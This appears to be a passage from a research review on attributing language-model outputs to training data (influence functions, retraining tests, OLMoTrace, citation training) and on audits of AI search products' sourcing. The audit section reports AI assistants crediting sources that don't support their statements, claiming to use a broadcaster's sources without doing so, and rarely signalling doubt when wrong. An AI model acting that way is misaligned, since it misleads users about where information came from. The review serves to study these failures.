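The sample matters more for the factual results, because an answer can't appear in the top 500 if no sampled document contains it. The 55% and 30% figures are therefore probably underestimates. The researchers also chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and there is less reason to expect the documents behind a wrong answer to contain the right one.

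### Retraining without the relevant sentences

None of these studies checked whether the model needed the documents that stated the fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked this by removing those documents and retraining the model. It tested both grammar and facts, using small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

The facts were relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model was tested on each fact with three differently worded templates, and had to choose from an average of about 32 possible answers. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer first for all three templates. The researchers considered only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training text, so that the model had a fair chance to learn them.

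For every such fact that a model had learned, they removed all the sentences mentioning both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned just one, if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions in total. Deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the training text too much. They then trained a new model on what was left:

| Training text | Facts tested | Accuracy with all sentences | Accuracy after removal | Learned facts lost |
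|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus (public-domain and openly licensed text) | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |

The net loss of three or four percentage points understates how much the models relied on the removed sentences. The Wikipedia model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts it had learned, or about 40%, and the model trained on Common Corpus lost about 46%. The retrained Wikipedia model must also have gained around 160 facts that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that if the original model wrongly chose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, removing the sentences about Warsaw could lead the retrained model to choose Prague.

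A fairer summary is that a little over half of the learned facts survived the removal of the sentences that most directly supported them. Some of the losses and gains could be due to chance, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained each version only once. Their filter could also have missed sentences that referred to an entity by an unusual name. But neither problem seems likely to explain all the surviving facts. Like Chang and colleagues' model, these models could often have predicted a fact from other training text about the entity.

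Grammar depended more on the removed sentences. The largest model chose the right reflexive pronoun, as in "The boy hurt himself", 75.0% of the time. After the researchers removed sentences with such pronouns, it scored 49.9%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers next tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. They used only facts that the original model had learned and the retrained model had not, so the removed sentences probably mattered. They ranked a sample of 5 million sentences together with all the sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact. Every fact had at least ten such sentences, so a ranking that favored them could have filled the top ten with them.

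When Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC, only 19% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned both entities in a fact, and 66% mentioned just one. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical result would mention Paris but not France. About 22% of the results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, since it gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

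The other results often expressed the right relation with the wrong entities, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany. Comparing the scores for right and wrong answers didn't help much, and it is possible only when someone already knows which answer is right. With the best method, at most 26% of the top ten results from this comparison mentioned both entities for the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% for the Common Corpus model. The comparison did much better for some grammatical constructions, with up to 86% of the top ten containing the relevant one.

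But a sentence that mentions only one entity isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers had also removed many such sentences, which may be partly why the retrained model lost the fact. These sentences are also far more common than sentences about both entities. Because the scoring counts them as failures, 19% is a good measure of how often the method finds a sentence that could support the fact, but it is doubtful as a measure of how often the method finds a true cause.

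### Spread-out influence or poor estimates

These findings may mean that influence really is spread over many documents that each contain little about the fact. Or the model may have learned the fact from a few easily recognizable documents, and the influence estimates may be too inaccurate to identify them.

The best evidence for the first interpretation comes from Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment and doesn't use influence scores. More than half of the learned facts remained when the obvious sources were removed, so other text must have been enough for the model to learn them. The results for reasoning also make sense if a model learns a method from many examples.

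But several tests from 2026 show that the estimates are often poor. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that follow the model through training, unlike EK-FAC and TrackStar, which start from the finished model. They compared the estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step and then rerunning the rest of training. Most of these methods assume that training used simple gradient descent, but developers usually use AdamW, which also takes account of earlier gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter.

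Correcting this assumption made a large difference. The figures below are rank correlations with the true effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The ranges cover three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights.

| Model | Assuming simple gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37–0.48 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.16–0.33 | 0.28–0.67 |

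Many of the earlier errors therefore came from the method, not from a lack of influential examples. The corrected estimates still got worse as the learning rate increased and as more training followed the removed example. This suggests they would be less reliable for facts that a large model learns early in a long training run. However, the results come from further training of existing models and may not carry over to initial training.

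The choice of method can reverse a result. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a model slightly toward its own output, and separately away from it, then looked for the training passages whose loss differed most between the two versions. They repeated the extra-training-step test on a small model trained on Wikipedia, using each method's top ten passages. Their method's passages changed the probability of the output by 77.7% and BM25's by 57.0%. TrackStar's changed it by 8.9%, almost the same as the 8.8% for random passages.

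Chang and colleagues found the opposite, that TrackStar's passages had more effect than BM25's. Berdoz and colleagues used a simplified TrackStar, traced whole sentences instead of short answers, and counted changes in either direction, so the two results may not conflict. They also retrained a model without the passages each method ranked highest, and removing the passages their own method ranked highest did the most damage. But this test covered only four generated sentences from a model trained on 2 million tokens of literature.

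Sindlinger and colleagues found large differences between versions of a single method. When they calculated K-FAC scores as Grosse and colleagues had, by processing many queries together, the rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from their other versions. Yet this version was at most six percentage points worse than the best one at finding relevant sentences. That could happen if many sentences have similar influence, so different methods pick different ones with equal justification.

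### When removing influential examples changes little

For someone who wants to know what caused an answer, the most important test is whether removing the top-ranked documents changes it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to respond. They studied how often four models, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer questions that have no known answer.

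They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage this behavior and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. One of the encouraging examples asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its answer explained that a fictional character doesn't have one. The researchers then deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, and retrained the models.

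The effects were weak, inconsistent, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weights by other amounts didn't produce a clear pattern either. But when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage declining, the models' behavior changed strongly in the intended direction. Rewriting the same number of random examples had much less effect.

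The scores therefore identified examples relevant to the behavior but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. Redundancy in the remaining 97.5% of the data could explain the weak effects, but it is a weaker explanation for the effects in the wrong direction, unless those were mostly noise.

The influence formula can't account for redundancy, because it assumes that the effects of separate examples add up. Suppose the earlier dataset had a second 10, making it 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, with a mean of 5.2. The formula predicts that removing either 10 would shift the mean by −0.96, and removing both by −1.92. Removing both actually shifts it by −3.2. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a grammar study that involved training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed, warns that influence functions may miss cases where only removing a whole group has a measurable effect.

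Scoring whole documents can also make a fairly concentrated cause look spread across the whole collection. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Zachary Coalson and colleagues to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When Coalson and colleagues instead used more specific scores to pick out about 2% of the tokens and trained the model against producing them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. The comparison isn't exact, because training against a token is a stronger intervention than deleting it, but the document scores had evidently mixed toxic passages with common words and other irrelevant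 material.

The tests partly support both interpretations. Influence is spread across documents for many facts and for simple reasoning, because models can learn the same thing from different documents. But the estimates are too unreliable to show how widely it is spread or which particular document caused an answer. They are more useful for finding groups of documents that are relevant in some way. As with passages in a prompt, a low score doesn't establish that a document was irrelevant, and with influence functions the approximation could also have failed.

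These conclusions rest on small models. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model was the size of GPT-2 medium, and the largest in any of these studies was Grosse and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model from 2023. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that influence and support may agree more closely in stronger models, but nobody has repeated the retraining test on a model close to the size of today's leading ones.

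The experiments provide the least evidence about facts found on only one page, which Feldman's theory suggests should be the easiest to attribute. Sindlinger and colleagues excluded such facts by requiring at least ten mentions, and studies that sample the training data would usually miss the page. A better test would control how many documents state each fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind. It keeps the training procedure fixed and separately varies the number of facts, the amount of repetition and the number of distracting documents.

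## Models built or trained to report where their knowledge came from

Researchers use influence estimates to try to work out where a model's knowledge came from when the model wasn't designed to keep track. Developers could instead make the training text searchable, or train a model to name its sources as it answers.

### Searching the training text for exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool from Ai2 for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. It highlights phrases in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For the largest model it covered, which has 32 billion parameters, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

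Searching all that text for every answer would take too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps in each of the index's 12 parts. The closest matches are next to each other in the list, so one lookup for each starting point in the answer finds the longest run of tokens from there that also occurs in the training text.

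The program discards any run that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These runs tend to be long or to contain unusual words. For each run it keeps, the program fetches up to ten documents and uses BM25 keyword scores to rank them by how well they match the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

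Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's answer or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace finds pages with the same words. But a page could contain those words in a sentence that calls the claim a myth. An AI judge rated only 63% of the top-ranked documents as on topic.

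A match is also weak evidence that the model learned a fact from that page. If a phrase occurs more than ten times, OLMoTrace picks ten occurrences at random. The model may also have learned the fact from other pages that word it differently. *DataDignity* (2026) offers a way to test for such mistakes, using 3,537 articles about invented subjects. Because the subjects are invented, researchers know the true source of an answer and can check whether a method instead picks documents that merely share its topic or wording.

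Exact matching often misses rewritten ideas. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that many other programs share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but above 15 tokens it trailed by 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. The same problem arises when a model calculates George Harrison's age from two dates, because neither source has to contain any distinctive part of the resulting sentence.

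Even text that a model produces with great confidence may have no exact source. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, could not match a substantial portion of such passages to the training data. This kind of matching also requires access to all of that data, which many developers keep secret. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception. Its full release lets people search for the origins of the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

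### Teaching a model the names of its documents

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model itself name the document its answer came from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on these documents. They then taught it to answer and cite using questions about half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

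When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of a document, the model learned to produce it after reading the whole document, but not after stating a single fact. Putting it after every sentence fixed this. The model then answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers, so it got both right about 42% of the time. With random numbers as identifiers, it named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers.

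Training with identifiers didn't make the model's answers to these questions worse; a model trained without them scored 80.9%. But repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Another version added less text by putting the identifier only at the end, and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This harmed its predictions less but made every answer longer.

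Because the people were invented and each fact appeared in only one document, a correct citation must name the document the model learned the fact from. This is unusually good evidence about what caused the model to know the fact, but it doesn't show that the model used the link to the document when it answered, since it wrote the answer before the identifier. For a fact found on many pages, a model trained this way could name a page that supports the answer but had little effect on it.

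The design also avoids the hardest part of synthesis, citing several documents, which Khalifa and colleagues left to future work. They also found that documents containing more facts were harder to cite.

### Real documents and combined claims

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real documents and to questions that need several of them. Their collection of about 390 million tokens includes Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of fictional documents. The models, which have between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, identify documents by title and can cite only titles in the collection.

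Adding the title at the end of each document, which the paper calls passive indexing, worked badly. So did repeating the title after each fact, although that method had worked on the invented biographies. Huang and colleagues therefore had other models write two kinds of extra training text. In the first, a question names a document and asks about something in it, which teaches the model being trained to go from a title to its facts. In the second, a program gathers two to four related passages from different documents, and a model writes a question that draws on them together. The answer gives the source's title after each statement, which teaches the model being trained to go from facts to titles. The extra text came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the size of the original collection.

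In the results for Qwen2.5 7B below, a citation in the last two sets counts as correct only if it matches the expected document:

| Question set | Answer score, passive | Answer score, with extra text | Citation precision, passive | Citation precision, with extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (Wikipedia, several facts) | 21.5 | 27.6 | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| ELI5 (web pages, several facts) | 14.5 | 17.6 | 8.9% | 29.3% |
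| SciQAG (scientific papers, one fact) | 65.7 | 66.6 | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| RepliQA (fictional documents, one fact) | 24.8 | 31.9 | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Answers improved on every set, so learning to cite did not appear to make them worse. But the extra text repeated the facts many times in different words, which would help a model answer whether or not it learned to cite. A fairer test would compare the model with a second one trained on the same text without the titles.

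The citations are still wrong most of the time, and no model in the main tests exceeded 41% precision on any dataset. GPT-4.1, now well behind the best models, gave much better answers but scored 23.0% for citations on ASQA and zero on ELI5 and SciQAG. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1, because Huang and colleagues couldn't restrict it to the list of titles, and a language model had made up some of the web pages' titles.

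Guessing from the subject can't explain all of the model's correct citations. On RepliQA, the right title ranked 208th out of 6,822 on average by similarity to the question and answer. In a separate test on that set, the model's citation precision was 55.9% when the right title was easy to guess and 40.0% when it was very hard to guess.

Huang and colleagues also measured how well the models could use what they had memorized:

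| What the model sees | Passive indexing, repeated | With extra text |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and its correct answer | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 6.0% | 54.2% |

The percentages are how often the model's first choice of title was right. Repetition taught the model to recognize a document, but rarely to name it as the source of a fact. The low scores in earlier tests were therefore partly due to a lack of practice at linking facts to titles. More practice kept helping up to the largest amount tested, 16 times the original text.

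It is less clear whether the model can cite several documents for one combined claim. It can attach more than one title to a statement, and its training included questions that draw on several documents. But answers to ASQA and ELI5 questions can use several documents by stating one fact per sentence, each with its own source. Citation recall on these sets was almost the same as precision (31.1% and 30.9% on ASQA), as we would expect if nearly every statement had a single citation. The reported averages don't separate claims like Harrison's age, which need two documents, from the rest.

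The evidence that models learned their answers from the documents they cite is also mixed. RepliQA's stories are fictional and newer than the models, so the models very likely learned the answers from the expected documents. This is less certain for Wikipedia, because the 7-billion-parameter model had evidently learned many of the facts and titles earlier. When Huang and colleagues taught it only the answer format, without training it on the collection, it already scored 19.1 for answers on ASQA and 20.0% for citation precision. A correct Wikipedia title therefore shows support for a claim, but not which page the model learned it from.

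Retrieval remains the better choice when the search works. With a good search program, only the system that retrieved documents was right on 38.6% of RepliQA questions, and only the system relying on memory was right on 8.3%. With a poor search program, the figures were 9.9% and 22.0%.

### Naming a dataset instead of a document

A developer who wants to know why a model gives dangerous advice may need only the name of the dataset responsible. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets, covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous knowledge. Each model saw every example both in its ordinary form and with a special debugging token before the question and a tag for the dataset after the answer. When a developer adds the token to a question, the model answers and then gives a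 tag.

The tags were right for 95.9% of test questions with Llama 3 and 95.7% with Qwen3. The tagged models' ordinary answers were also better on average than those of models trained without tags, although the Llama version did worse on hazardous knowledge. Training on every example in more than one form may have helped.

However, a separate model with only 1 billion parameters, trained to recognize the five datasets from text and given no access to the larger models' weights, scored 98.0% and 98.6%. The datasets evidently differ so much that a program can identify them without any information about what influenced an answer, and DebugLM could be doing the same.

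Mo and colleagues present several results as evidence of something deeper. In one test, they rewrote the questions about invented authors, and both models gave the right tag every time. But all 576 questions came from the same dataset, so a model that always gave that tag to questions about obscure authors would also score 100%. In another test, where the models had to answer with a single letter, DebugLM kept a high score while methods that matched the output to training text did very badly. But DebugLM still received the question, which alone may have been enough to identify the dataset.

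DebugLM also outperformed the other methods when Mo and colleagues replaced the single tag for invented authors with 199 tags, one for each author. They then tested questions that combine two separately tagged sources. They sampled ten outputs for each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, whatever other tags appeared. DebugLM succeeded in over 99% of cases, but it answered only 30.1% of the questions correctly with Llama 3 and 21.3% with Qwen3. In most of the successes, the model named both sources but did not combine them correctly.

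A causal test would remove one dataset, retrain the model and check whether the behavior disappears. With only five datasets, this would take five extra training runs per model. Mo and colleagues tested only whether the tags matched the datasets the questions came from. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

### Building the link into the network

In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) tried to trace decisions to single training examples. They worked with networks trained on small image collections, not language models. Their simplest network has one output for each training image. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, it selects the training image it scores as the best match and answers with that image's label.

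This design produced a sharp tradeoff between recognizing training images and categorizing pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network trained only to name each exact image recognized 99.7% of its training images but put just 30.3% of pictures in the right category. Replacing the exact image with another from the same category half of the time during training raised categorization to 65.1% but lowered recognition to 47.3%. A larger design with separate branches for the two tasks reached 83.2% on categorization and 99.4% on recognition, removing most of the conflict.

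It also weakens the connection between the named image and the decision, because one branch can choose the category without using the other branch's choice. The recognition scores measure whether the network can identify an image it has already seen. A new image has no correct match in the training set, so the scores can't show which examples shaped the network's decision about it. Kayyam and colleagues didn't check this by retraining without individual examples, which they considered infeasible.

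The design would be very hard to apply to a language model. For 60,000 images, the final layer has 123 million of the network's 129 million parameters, or 2,048 per image. At that rate, indexing OLMo's 3.2 billion training documents would take about 6.6 trillion parameters. Kayyam and colleagues also found that the network names examples less accurately as the training set grows, and they suggest indexing only a selection of the examples.

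Prototypes offer a more compact link. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built a language model whose last step adds up contributions from a limited number of learned patterns. Training pulls each of these patterns, or prototypes, toward a group of similar passages. The score for every possible next token is

score = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_k·s_k + remainder

where sᵢ is the score that prototype i gives the token, aᵢ is how strongly the current text activates that prototype, and the remainder covers whatever the prototypes don't explain. The formula gives each prototype's contribution to the score exactly, but tracing a prototype back to particular training passages still requires an estimate.

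Models of this kind with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 50 billion tokens, scored better than ordinary models or within 2.5 percentage points of them. Attribution was about 500 times faster than with EK-FAC. Ley and colleagues checked their rankings of training passages mainly against EK-FAC's, using a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They don't regard EK-FAC's rankings as the truth. The two methods often agreed, but both could be wrong about what removing a passage would do.

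The largest model in this group is Steerling-8B. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens and made it route much of each prediction through concepts that people can recognize. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so some of that gap probably comes from less training. In smaller experiments, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B can also show training examples related to an answer, but it finds them by similarity, so, like OLMoTrace's matching phrases, they may have had no effect on the answer.

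### When another model wrote the training text

All of these methods treat the training text as the original source, but that text is increasingly written by other models. If a model takes Harrison's birth date from one document and his album's release date from another, then publishes an article giving his age at the release, a later model may learn the age from that article. Even a perfect report of the later model's source would name only the article, so the reader can't find the two original documents unless the article cites them.

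A developer can prevent this by recording the sources when producing the text. Huang and colleagues put the source passages in the prompt of the model that wrote their extra training text, and the model cited the passages' titles in its answers. They removed the roughly 5% of multi-document examples that cited invalid titles. A real title attached to the wrong statement would still pass that check, and a model trained on the text would learn the wrong source for that statement.

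Without such a record, an investigator might at least try to identify the model that wrote a passage. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested this on passages about financial risk from seven language models. He trained one classifier on the words in the passages and another based on a small neural language model, then had other models rewrite the passages:

| Passages | Word-based classifier | Neural classifier |
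|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to avoid identification | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% |

The neural classifier did worse on the last group than random guessing, which would be right about 14% of the time. A classifier allowed to decline to answer still named a single wrong model 40.8% of the time for passages rewritten in the style of company filings.

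Some clues to the original model remained after rewriting. When Armstrong included rewritten passages in the training data, a classifier based on character sequences identified the original model at least 99.3% of the time for every kind of rewriting. It did less well when one kind was missing from its training, and its accuracy fell to 83.4% on text rewritten in the style of company filings. An investigator would therefore need to anticipate how someone might rewrite the text. Armstrong tested only four kinds of rewriting, all in one subject area.

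The classifier still distinguished generated text from human text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. But the human passages were paragraphs from company filings and the generated ones were summaries, so the classifier may have relied partly on that difference. Identifying the model that wrote a text also doesn't reveal where the model got its information. If a classifier correctly identified a Qwen model as the writer of the article about Harrison, the investigator would still have to find out where that model got the two dates.

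## Audits of AI search and research products

Companies that sell AI search rarely disclose their training data or a full list of what a system read before answering. Outside auditors therefore work mostly from the answer, its links and the pages they lead to. They can use this evidence to test whether current systems tend to lose track of their sources, but they can rarely determine why.

### Four search products in 2023

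In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to four early products. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Annotators applied the "according to" test to each sentence and expected a citation for every statement about the world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision).

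| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1–5) | Overlap with source wording (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

YouChat pulls the average recall down a long way. The other three products average 65%.

Annotators tended to find products with higher citation precision less useful. The correlation was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, because copied text nearly always matches its source but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, so its answer was of little use even though its citations were accurate.

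A correlation over four products is weak evidence, however strong it looks. If usefulness were unrelated to precision, a ranking at least this close to a perfect reversal would still occur 17% of the time (in 4 of the 24 possible orders). The usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points. And the pattern depends on the citation measure. Among Bing Chat, NeevaAI and Perplexity, the products with higher recall were rated more useful.

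The products also differed in ways other than citation. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions, while the others answered almost all of them. Copying doesn't explain every result either, since Perplexity copied least and still came second on precision. Bing Chat's answer about evolution looks like a search failure, because copying from a relevant page could have produced an accurate and useful answer. The controlled experiment by Worledge and colleagues is much better evidence for a tradeoff.

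Comparing types of question is more informative, because the products stay the same. Average recall was 63.4% for Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia, about 53% for those without one, and 44.3% for the All Souls essay topics. This pattern would fit synthesis making citation harder. But relevant pages are also harder to find for essay questions, and Liu and colleagues think recall depends mainly on finding them, so the audit can't separate the two explanations.

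### Medical answers and news answers

*SourceCheckup* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) used an automated pipeline to check medical answers against their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) discusses this work and notes that even a source that supports a claim may not be good enough for the decision at hand.

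*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant problem in 45% and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems covered cited pages that didn't support the text, answers with no sources, and statements about where information came from that were false or couldn't be checked.

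The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Each assistant supplied about a quarter of the responses, so Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems. The other three averaged 18%.

Much of Gemini's trouble involved missing or inadequate links. It gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its responses. In 54%, it credited an organization without a link that supported the attribution, while no other assistant did this in more than 4% of responses. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed several points to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC News.

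The journalists' wording may have encouraged this. They began each question by asking for the broadcaster's own sources to be used where possible, and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini claimed to use them without doing so. Few ordinary users phrase questions like that, so the 72% may be too high an estimate of what they see. The judges also had a stake in the outcome, since they worked for organizations that want AI companies to credit them more prominently.

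Some of the failures involved no synthesis. In May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and cited Wikipedia's article on Yle for a detail about his career.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over six months. On the BBC's own questions, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The products changed between rounds, as the first used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants, so the comparison doesn't measure the progress of any one product. It does suggest that rates from 2025 are a poor guide to products at the end of 2026. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's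 *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Errors with nothing to combine

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested source attribution in a task that required no synthesis. It copied one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

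Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times in 200 attempts but signaled doubt only 15 times. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

The tools didn't have to condense anything or draw a conclusion, so synthesis can't have caused these errors. Some publishers forbid AI companies' programs from reading their sites, which explains some of the errors but not all. Gemini gave only one completely correct answer, even though ten of the 20 publishers allowed its program in. Copilot's program wasn't blocked by any of them, but it declined more questions than it answered.

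The Tow Center ran each query only once, and AI search tools are not usually asked to recognize an excerpt. A system that has already retrieved a page, with its address attached, only has to copy the address. The test therefore shows that search and link handling can fail without synthesis, but not how many of the bad citations in ordinary answers come from those failures. Broken links, at least, are avoidable, since software can check that a page opens before showing the link. In later tests by Onweller and colleagues, links from commercial models nearly always worked.

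### Pages read and pages cited

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a log of the pages each system visited, which most auditors lack. It covers 13,929 answers from LMArena, a site where two models answer the same user's question side by side. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from 11 search-enabled models, all now outdated, by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

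For each answer, they subtracted the number of pages it cited from the number of pages in the log. They ignored citations that weren't in the log, so an answer could have a counted citation only if the system had visited a page. The share in the last row below is calculated from their counts.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
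| Answers with no pages visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no citations, where the system visited pages | 2% | 88% | 9% |

GPT-4o's near-perfect record is probably misleading. Strauss and colleagues think OpenAI trimmed its logs to little more than the pages the model cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations didn't appear in the logs, which suggests that the logs were incomplete or that the model cited some pages from memory.

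When Gemini visited web pages, it cited none of them 88% of the time, compared with 9% for Sonar. Both systems were combining web pages to answer questions from the same pool of users. A system that has a list of the pages it visited can at least show that list, so omitting all sources is a product choice that synthesis doesn't require. However, the answers came through the companies' APIs, and their own apps may show sources differently.

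Strauss and colleagues also used the paired answers to estimate how many more citations a system gives for each extra page it visits. Among the 11 models, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, with versions of Sonar at both ends. A system that visited ten more pages than its rival on the same question would give about two more citations at the lowest rate and four or five more at the highest. The rates varied much more between one company's models than between companies, as one would expect if settings and search methods matter. However, the comparison doesn't identify which setting made the difference, and the rates don't measure whether the systems cited the right pages.

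An uncited page may also be redundant. If a system visits ten pages that all give George Harrison's date of birth, one citation is enough for a reader to check it. The other nine publishers may feel they deserve credit, and the study is mainly about that kind of credit. But a system could close its gap by citing all ten pages after every sentence, which would make its citations less precise and harder to use. Strauss and colleagues didn't test whether the cited pages supported the answers.

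### Audits from 2026

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 old Google searches to audit Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and GPT-4o-mini with web search. Google showed a summary for 57.8% of the searches, with an average of seven sources, while GPT-4o-mini cited a median of three.

One audit split a sample of AI answers into single factual statements and used a small entailment model to estimate how well each cited page supported them. It then compared different kinds of pages with the other pages cited for the same answer. In Google's summaries, Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above average, while forum and social media pages scored 22.1 points below and pages under 200 words scored 17.7 points below.

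Huang and colleagues conclude that Google lists forums such as Reddit among its sources but takes little from them. If so, the list gives a false impression of where the answer came from. But their method measures how well a page supports the answer, which doesn't establish whether the system used that page. Wikipedia may score well because it covers most of what any answer would include, even if the system didn't rely on it. A short page has less text that could support a statement, and an entailment model trained on ordinary prose may handle forum posts badly. The researchers didn't check the entailment scores by hand, and they couldn't download every page. The finding is best taken as a sign that sources in the same list can support very different amounts of the answer.

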